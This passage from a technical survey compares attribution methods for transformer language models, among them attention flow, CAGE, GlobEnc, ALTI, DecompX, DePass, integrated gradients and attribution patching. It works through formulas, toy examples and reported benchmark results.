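*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of flow in encoders. Flow ignores the predicted class, and the way it divides credit is ambiguous. The paper replaces the attention weights with other capacities. One version uses the gradient of the output score with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the score would rise if that weight increased slightly. Another, called AGF, multiplies this gradient by the attention weight. The gradients make the scores depend on the predicted class, but both versions set negative values to zero before averaging over heads, so the scores still can't show that a word counted against that class.

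Computing one flow for all the tokens together always gives a unique maximum total, but there may be more than one way to divide that total among the tokens. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same point, and the only link out of that point also has a capacity of 0.5. The total is 0.5, but the tokens could supply it in any proportion, including all of it from one token. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solve this by adding a penalty that grows as the flow through a link approaches zero or the link's full capacity. The penalized problem has exactly one solution, which in this case splits the flow equally.

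They also use the unique solution to settle a theoretical dispute. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) had claimed that flows are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when the player joins, over every order in which the players could join. Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens compete for capacity, so what one token adds depends on which tokens are already there. In the two-token example, whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing.

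Both replacement proofs avoid this problem by defining the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of their individual flows. Each token then adds its own flow regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, so its flow is its Shapley value. Metzger and colleagues call their version of this result trivial, which seems right. Any set of scores can be called Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, so calling flows Shapley values is not evidence that they match what the model relies on.

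Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in five text-classification datasets, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the average drop in the probability that BERT assigned to its original label. A larger drop is better. They compared their method with others, including AttCAT, which combines attention weights, gradients and hidden features without computing a flow.

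| | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow from attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

AGF had the best score of the 14 methods on every dataset except Yelp. Much of its advantage seems to come from the gradients, since flow from attention weights alone did clearly worse. AttCAT's results also suggest this, as it came within about 0.02 of AGF on every dataset except IMDb. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which is evidence against rollout being a reliable improvement, even in encoders, where causal masking isn't the problem.

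### Following influence through generated text

Rollout and flow trace influence through the layers of one run of the model. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs once for each token, and every token it generates becomes part of the input for the next run. A sentence in the prompt can therefore affect the final answer indirectly, by changing an intermediate step that the answer depends on.

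Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed CAGE to include these indirect effects. It starts with any ordinary attribution method and uses it to score how much each generated token depends on all the tokens before it, both in the prompt and in the generated text. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales each generated token's scores to sum to 1. These scores form a matrix $A$, in which the rows for prompt tokens contain only zeros. The total influence along all routes is

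$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum has a finite number of terms, because every step leads to an earlier token and no route can continue past the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer. The step depends on the first sentence with a score of 0.9 and on the second with 0.1. The answer depends on the first sentence with a score of 0.1, on the second with 0.3, and on the intermediate step with 0.6. If we count only direct effects, the second sentence seems three times as important as the first. If we also count the effects through the intermediate step, the first sentence scores $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and the second scores $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

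Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, working with whole sentences to save computation. They combined it with five attribution methods and compared each combination with that method's direct scores. When they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE in all 80 comparisons they report in the main text. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks, which involved copying facts and answering questions in several steps.

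For the maths problems, they also inserted irrelevant sentences and counted how many of the relevant ones got 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With attributions based on removing sentences, the figure for the smaller Llama model rose from 0.24 to 0.42. This measure assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally, which may not be true of a model's actual reasoning, so the deletion results are better evidence that the indirect routes matter.

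Like rollout, CAGE assumes that each step divides a fixed total of influence. It rescales the scores for each generated word to sum to 1, which can exaggerate weak effects. If the model would have written a particular word after almost any prompt, all of that word's scores are tiny, but CAGE still scales them up. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that had no effect. Walker and Ewetz report that the scores became much less faithful when they dropped either rule, since negative values can cancel out or change sign repeatedly along a route.

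More recent methods differ in how they handle these indirect and negative effects. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which takes the credit absorbed by generated tokens and traces it back through a limited number of steps. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each effect. It measures how much masking the context changes the log-probability of a fixed response, then divides that change among the context tokens by working backward through the model's operations. A token that made the response less likely can therefore get a negative score. On an attention-based model, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant facts hidden in long texts than FlashTrace did.

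## Adding residual connections, normalization and feed-forward blocks

A method with access to the model's vectors can measure the effects of residual connections, normalization and feed-forward blocks, whereas attention rollout assumes that the residual connection contributes a fixed half of each layer's output. Researchers added these components to an analysis of BERT one at a time, and each addition changed which tokens the output was attributed to.

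### How much a position keeps

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their norm-based analysis to BERT's whole attention block, which consists of the heads, the residual connection and the normalization that follows. They write the block's output at position $i$ as a sum with one part for each position in the text:

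$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g_i\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h_j\Big) + g_i\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ii} f^h_i + x_i\Big) + \beta, \qquad g_i(u) = \frac{u - \text{mean}(u)}{s_i} \odot \gamma$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries before normalization, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, and $s_i$ is a known number once the model has run, so the parts add up exactly to the output. However, the equation doesn't give the value $s_i$ would have had if a token had been missing.

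The first term contains everything that comes from other positions, and the second contains what position $i$ keeps, either by attending to itself or through the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues compare the lengths of the two in a context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from position } i\|}$$

They computed this ratio on 992 Wikipedia passages, adding components step by step.

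| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's fixed half for the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Transformed vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In BERT, the average position keeps about four fifths of its hidden vector in each layer, although attention weights alone suggest that almost all of the vector comes from other positions. Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed share of one half, which overstates the mixing by a factor of more than two. The error compounds with depth. If we treat the mixing ratios as shares of the vector and apply them in all 12 layers, about 8% of a vector stays in place through the whole model, compared with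 0.03% at rollout's ratio.

The residual connection dominates because the vectors the heads add are short. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and much of the attention weight falls on positions whose transformed vectors are especially short. The learned factors in the normalization reduce the heads' contribution a little more. Smaller models mix more, with an average mixing ratio of 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

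The ratio also varies widely between tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. In the middle and later layers, it is 19% to 30% at the masked positions that BERT must predict, compared with 15% to 20% overall, which makes sense because a masked position has no word of its own to preserve. Common words take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large, but not in the smaller versions.

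These figures seem to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a position's own token has a median share of only 30.6% after one layer. Much of the gap could come from the order of operations. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from other positions and then take the length of the sum, whereas hidden token attribution takes a size for each token and then adds up the sizes. If a position keeps a vector of length 1 and receives vectors of length 0.05 from 57 other tokens, all at right angles, the 57 lengths add up to 2.85, which leaves the position's own token with a share of 26%. But the sum of the 57 vectors has a length of only 0.38, which gives a mixing ratio of 27% and leaves the position with a share of 73%.

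### GlobEnc and the two normalizations

The mixing ratio describes only one attention block. To trace credit through the whole model, *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the split to the end of each layer and then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does. It includes the residual connection around the feed-forward block and the normalization after it. Because the feed-forward block is nonlinear, GlobEnc omits its output, so the block affects the result only through the divisor in that normalization.

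They trained BERT on three classification tasks, including SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and HateXplain (social media posts), and scored each token's contribution to the final hidden vector of the classification marker. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and gradient-times-input saliency, which multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient of the correct label's score, entry by entry, and takes the length of the resulting vector.

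| Scores that rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights with a fixed half for the residual connection | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights with measured mixing ratios | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with a fixed half for the residual connection | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms with the actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
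| The same, with the normalization after attention | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measuring the residual connection helped a great deal, whether the scores were computed from attention weights or from norms. Combining layers also mattered, because GlobEnc's scores from the last layer alone had a correlation of only 0.41 on SST-2.

The drop from 0.73 to −0.21 is strange because it occurs when the method includes a component that is part of the model. Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in the learned factors $\gamma$. Each normalization in BERT has a few factors far from the average, and those of the two normalizations in a layer tend to be opposites, so where one shrinks an entry, the other enlarges it. The researchers suspect that the two effects largely cancel out.

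Including only one of a layer's two normalizations could reverse a ranking of tokens. Suppose one token's part of a vector is (2, 0) and another's is (0, 1). If the normalization after attention multiplies the entries by 0.2 and 1, the lengths change from 2 and 1 to 0.4 and 1, and the second token ranks higher. If the normalization at the end of the layer then multiplies the entries by 5 and 1, the lengths return to 2 and 1. A method that stops after the first normalization would measure a distortion that the second one removes.

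These correlations all measure agreement with another attribution method, not with what BERT relies on. A test that deletes words gives rather different results for the same methods.

### ALTI scores closeness to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ran such a test for their own method, ALTI. It uses the same split of the attention block as Kobayashi and colleagues but objects to scoring the parts by length. A long part may point away from the output, and a few entries with very large values can dominate a Euclidean length because it squares them. ALTI instead scores a part by how close it lies to the whole output. If $T_{ij}$ is the part from position $j$, its contribution is

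$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - T_{ij}\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - T_{ik}\|_1)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part equal to the output gets the highest possible score before rescaling, while a part at least as far from the output as the zero vector is gets nothing. ALTI then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

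The formula can also penalize a part for being too large. If the parts are the single numbers 1, −1 and 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the third part gets all the credit. The first part has the same sign as the output but gets zero because it exceeds the output by 0.5. That is sensible here, since the first two parts cancel, but ALTI would also give zero to any one-dimensional part more than twice the size of the output.

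The deletion test removed up to half of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and measured the average drop in the probability of BERT's original label. A larger drop indicates better attribution scores.

| | SST-2 | IMDb | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Norms, with the normalization after attention | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
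| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Integrated gradients are a variant that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Ferrando and colleagues used the same length-based version of gradient times input as the GlobEnc study. ALTI clearly beat it, so a method that agreed with it perfectly would have done worse than ALTI. The collapse in the GlobEnc study also looks much less serious in their results, where norms that include only the normalization after attention did somewhat worse than GlobEnc on film reviews and slightly better on verb agreement.

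Most of ALTI's gain comes from replacing length with closeness to the output, since switching from Euclidean distance to absolute values adds little. ALTI stops after the normalization that follows attention, and adding the later normalization made almost no difference. Including one normalization without the other therefore seems to be a problem mainly when a method scores parts by length.

Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's rankings varied less across the models than gradient rankings did, which the researchers count as robustness. This is weak evidence that the rankings are accurate, because a method that ignored the model would give the same ranking every time.

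### Carrying whole vectors through the layers

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each part to a single number in every layer before combining layers. That discards information that later layers need. Suppose the hidden vectors are single numbers and two positions each hold something from tokens A and B:

| | Part from A | Part from B | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Position 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

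A contributes 1 to the vector at one position and −1 to the vector at another, while B contributes 0.2 to each, so A supplies 83% of each vector by size. In the next layer, a third position takes the average of the two vectors and keeps nothing of its own. Multiplying the shares across the layers still gives A 83% of the credit. But A's parts cancel in the average, so the new vector, 0.2, comes entirely from B. Better scores within each layer can't fix this, because the signs are discarded before the layers' scores are combined.

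Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid the problem by keeping the vectors. They split every hidden vector into one vector per input token, $x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^l$, and send each of these through the model separately. At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. An attention block then adds up token $k$'s parts from all the positions it attends to,

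$$\sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x^{l-1}_{j \leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h,$$

and opposite parts cancel just as they do in the model. DecompX uses the attention weights from the original run, so a token gets no credit for changing where a head attends. It handles normalization with the same exact split as before. It also divides each learned bias among the tokens, with more going to those whose parts are long and well aligned with the bias in either direction.

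The feed-forward block needs an approximation, because applying its nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. For each neuron, DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies each token's part of the input by that ratio, so the parts still add up to the true output. If tokens A and B contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron that passes positive inputs through unchanged, its input and output are both 2, the ratio is 1, and the tokens are assigned 3 and −1.

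The slope rule doesn't register the effect of tokens that switch a neuron off. If token A sends 1 and token B sends −3, the total is −2 and the neuron outputs 0, so the slope is 0 and neither token receives any attribution. Without B, the neuron would have output 1. The split correctly describes what each token contributed, but it doesn't show the model's reliance on B at this neuron.

DecompX finally carries the vectors through the classifier on top of BERT, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each label. The token scores for a label sum to the model's score for that label. GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the last hidden vector, so replacing the classifier would not change their scores.

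To test the method, Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask token and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability over different amounts of masking.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
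| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The margin is large on all four tasks. In a separate test on SST-2 that kept only the top 10% of tokens, accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64% with DecompX, 7.34% with the next-best vector method and 15.6% with the best gradient method.

Part of DecompX's advantage over GlobEnc and ALTI comes from explaining the predicted label, which is what the test measures. When Modarressi and colleagues removed one component at a time, leaving out the classifier hurt performance most, followed by the feed-forward blocks, while leaving out the biases made little difference. But a version without all three still beat GlobEnc, which is good evidence that keeping whole vectors also helps. DecompX also beat gradient-based methods, which take the label into account too.

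### What feed-forward blocks do to the mix

A feed-forward block processes each position separately, but it can change how much each token contributes to a position's hidden vector. If the vector is the sum of (3, 0) from one token and (0, 1) from another, a block that drops the first entry and multiplies the second by five leaves only the second token's contribution.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much this happens in BERT, GPT-2 and several similar models. They divided each neuron's output among the tokens with integrated gradients, starting from an input of zero. This sounds more sophisticated than DecompX's slope, but it gives the same result. If token $j$ sends $s_j$ to a neuron with total input $s$ and nonlinear function $\phi$, where $\phi(0) = 0$, then

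$$s_j \int_0^1 \phi'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = s_j\, \frac{\phi(s)}{s}.$$

So the analysis has the same blind spot for tokens that switch a neuron off.

They compared maps of the norms before and after each component, and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 in BERT, and in early layers in GPT-2. The networks tended to strengthen links between pieces of the same word, or between words that form a longer expression. This wasn't just because those words often occur together, since the correlation with co-occurrence was at most 0.14. The linguistic categories are less certain, because one researcher assigned them by hand, and only to the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer.

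The residual connection and the next normalization then cancel much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network through the residual connection is more than twice as long as the network's output. The normalization shrinks the few entries that carry most of the change. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest normalization factors, the network's average effect on the map dropped to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

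This fits the small improvement that GlobEnc got from adding feed-forward blocks, but it fits less well with the larger drop when DecompX left them out. The difference may be because the blocks often change how a token's part affects the label more than they change its length. A map of norms would not show such a change, but DecompX would carry it through to the classifier.

### From BERT to large decoder-only models

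Decoder-only models are in one way easier to split, because they normalize the input to each block and so leave the hidden vector as a plain sum of everything the blocks have added. The formulas still need some adapting, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives a norm-based split for the normalization in Llama and Qwen, which doesn't subtract the mean. Some applications use the encoder methods unchanged. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), for example, uses GlobEnc and DecompX scores to choose which tokens to keep when shortening prompts for large language models. Those scores presumably reflect how much each token affects an encoder, which may differ from how much it affects the model that is given the prompt.

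ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, takes advantage of the plain sum. It multiplies every block's output at the last position by the column of the output matrix for the predicted token, which gives the amount that each block adds to that token's logit. It then splits each attention block's amount by position and uses ALTI to trace the positions back to tokens. In their example, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". One hidden vector adds 10 to the logit and consists half of "upon", while another adds 4 and consists a quarter of "upon". The word's contribution is therefore

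$$10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6.$$

ALTI-Logit keeps the sign of each effect on the logit, but it uses ALTI's positive shares to trace the layers below. It doesn't divide the feed-forward blocks' contributions among the tokens. On grammatical tasks with GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, it ranked the word that determines the correct form higher than gradient and deletion methods did. Tracing positions back to tokens helped most when that word was far from the prediction.

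Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended ALTI-Logit to Llama 3 and tested it on about 29,000 sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the subject's attribution rank. ALTI-Logit scored highest on GPT-2 small (0.81) and GPT-2 XL (0.85). On Llama 3.2, it scored only 0.62 with 1 billion parameters and 0.56 with 3 billion, while AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, scored 0.81 and 0.76. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to the start-of-text marker, so attention sinks may be part of the reason. ALTI-Logit leaves feed-forward blocks undivided in both GPT-2 and Llama, so that alone can't explain the reversal. A high score on this test means that a method picks out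 the grammatical subject, but a model could predict the right verb without using the subject.

The method for large decoders most similar to DecompX is DePass, which Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Like DecompX, it splits every hidden vector into one vector per input token and carries these through every layer with the attention weights fixed. This takes a lot of memory. For a text of 1,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, one layer's vectors take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

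DePass divides a neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over their inputs to the neuron. With inputs of 3 and −1 and an output of 2, the tokens get 1.96 and 0.04, where DecompX would give them 3 and −1. The parts again add up exactly, but that doesn't prove the division is right. A token that pushed the neuron down now gets a positive share of its output, and the shares depend on the length of the text. If one token contributes 3 to a neuron and 99 others contribute nothing, the first token gets only 17% of the output, because a softmax gives some weight even to inputs of zero.

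Even so, when Hong and colleagues masked the tokens DePass ranked highest, Llama-2-13B's probability of the correct answer fell more than when they masked those chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or rollout. When they kept only each method's top tokens, the methods did about equally well, with attention-based scores slightly ahead. They didn't compare DePass with DecompX, ALTI-Logit or relevance propagation in these tests, so the results don't show whether the softmax rule is better than the slope.

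Carrying whole vectors also lets a method explain something other than an output score. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in hidden vectors, then used DePass to find which tokens had pushed the vectors in that direction. They gave models questions together with false information and masked 30% of the misleading tokens. On one set of factual prompts, the false information cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 72.2% to 9.5%. Masking with DePass raised it to 55.6%, compared with 33.3% for an earlier method that masked tokens according to their own hidden vectors. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset; the two exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. Tracing information back to the original tokens usually found better tokens to mask than looking at each position's vector, which is fairly direct evidence that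 the information had moved between positions.

Another way to save memory is to work backward from the prediction, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* does. Its method starts with the components that add to the predicted token's logit and traces each one to the components that fed it, through attention heads and feed-forward blocks, until it reaches the embeddings. Because it follows only components whose credit exceeds a threshold, it doesn't need a separate vector for every pair of tokens and positions. But it can miss many small contributions that add up to a large one. It assumes that normalization comes before each block, as in GPT-2, and would need a different decomposition for BERT.

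## Gradients from the output back to the input

Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding, so they don't need the rules that ALTI, DecompX and similar methods use to divide up each part of the model. For one prompt, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass that produced the prediction and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass that computed the gradients for every token.

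### Every path at once

The chain rule makes a gradient a global attribution. In a model that normalizes before each block, a layer adds something to its input, so $x^l = x^{l-1} + F_l(x^{l-1})$. Here $x^l$ stands for the hidden vectors at all positions together, and $F_l$ for everything that the layer's attention heads and feed-forward block add. The derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input is then $I + J_l$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, and $J_l$, called a Jacobian, contains the derivatives of $F_l$. For two layers, the chain rule multiplies these matrices:

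$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

Each path through the two layers has one term, as in Ferrando and colleagues' example with two heads. Here the layers can also be nonlinear, since each $J_l$ describes how a layer responds near this input.

The Jacobians also include changes in where the heads attend. By the product rule, the derivative of a head's output $o_i = \sum_m a_{im} v_m$ with respect to the hidden vector at position $j$ is

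$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j} + \sum_m \frac{\partial a_{im}}{\partial x_j}\, v_m.$$

The first term is the value path. The second is the query-key path, which sums over all positions because a change at position $j$ can shift the attention weight on each of them. GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX hold the attention weights fixed, so they leave out the second term.

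A gradient gives only the total over all paths. If the hidden vectors were single numbers with $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = -2$, the four paths would contribute 1, 0.5, −2 and −1, and the gradient would be their sum, −1.5.

### From sensitivity to a share of the output

The plain gradient of a logit $z$ with respect to a token's embedding is a vector, and the token's score is usually that vector's length. This score measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the embedding, not how much the embedding contributed to the logit. Hidden token attribution does the same for a hidden vector instead of a logit.

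Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. The sum of these products estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. For the saver's two investments, the sum gives the true contributions. The GlobEnc and ALTI studies instead used the Euclidean length of the vector of products, which discards the sign and can change the ranking. For example, products of 3 and −3 have a sum of 0 but a length of about 4.2.

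The estimate is exact only if the model is linear. For example, if $f = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1, each input has a gradient of 1 and a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. Transformers contain many such products, because attention weights multiply value vectors and queries multiply keys.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

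$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline should be an input that carries no information, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the gradient times the step, and the integral adds up these changes. In the product example with a baseline of zero, each input gets 0.5.

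Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. If the path raised $x_1$ to 1 before moving $x_2$, then $x_1$ would get 0 and $x_2$ would get 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that such paths keep all the guarantees of the straight line except possibly symmetry, which requires equal scores for inputs with interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique, and gives several sets of axioms that do single them out. Someone who accepts one of these sets has a reason to use the straight line, but must still choose where it starts.

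### Flat, noisy and blank regions

Integrated gradients help most where a function has levelled off. For example, take the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. On the line from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradient of 1, as completeness requires. But with a baseline of 1.5, the gradient is 0 along the whole line, so the score is 0 again.

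*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar case as a failure of integrated gradients. It uses the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The gradient is 0 along the entire line from baseline to input, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. But the output is 0 at both ends, so there is no difference to divide among the inputs. Integrated gradients describe the change from a baseline, and the example shows only that they can't predict how the output would change if an input moved somewhere else.

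Gradients can also be too large. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. The gradient at one point of such a function is mostly noise. Integrated gradients from 0 recover the value almost exactly. SmoothGrad, an older method from image classification, reduces this noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

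In language models, integrated gradients has a problem because it averages gradients along a line from zero embeddings to the real ones, and most points on that line don't correspond to any text. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this line for a sentence in which LLaMA-3.2 described someone as "liberal". When the embeddings were at about 1% of their real size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, as one would expect from an attention sink. Normalization probably contributes to their size, since it magnifies a near-zero embedding and any small change to it. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The plain gradient pointed to "Columbia" in the sentence, but integrated gradients gave so much credit to the early tokens that "Columbia" was obscured. Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation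 as the plain gradient, because each of the 20 points on the line needs its own backward pass.

### Attended positions that compensate for each other

A softmax can flatten the gradient even when the attended content matters a great deal. Let $s_j$ be a head's score for position $j$ before the softmax, $a_j$ the resulting attention weight, and $g_j$ the derivative of the logit $z$ with respect to that weight. Raising $s_j$ increases $a_j$ and takes weight away from every other position. Adding up these effects gives

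$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big).$$

So a score matters only to the extent that its position is more or less useful than the weighted average. If several positions have nearly the same value and together receive nearly all the attention, each is about as useful as the average, and the derivative with respect to each of their scores is close to zero.

Suppose a head has attention weights of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), and the positions supply values of 1, 1 and 0 to the logit. The head contributes 0.99, but the derivative with respect to each of the first two attention scores is only about 0.005. If we block attention to the first position, the second takes over its weight and the contribution falls by about 0.01. If we block both, it falls to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues,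 2025) calls this attention self-repair. It reports self-repair in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. Those counts also depend on the thresholds chosen for which values are similar and which weights are significant.

Only the query-key path loses its gradient here. Both positions still receive attribution for their content through the value path, so token scores are less affected than scores for the queries and keys themselves.

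The derivative also vanishes when one position has nearly all the attention. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, dealt with this case while looking for a method that needs less computation than activation patching, which replaces one internal component's output with its value on another prompt and reruns the model. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion such components on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each position counts as one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change between the two prompts by its gradient. This is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

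Suppose a head gives one of two positions a weight of 0.99, and using the other prompt's key would reduce this to 0.01. The true change is −0.98, but extending the slope at 0.99 gives only −0.09. AtP\*, the corrected method, recomputes the softmax with the new query or key and multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

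AtP\* also addresses cancellation between paths. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If a linear estimate puts the effect through later layers at −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the component could drop far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. This requires a backward pass per layer.

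Researchers compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative except AtP\*, which improved on it. On a factual prompt in the largest model, most of the gain for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped find a few important neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but it helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

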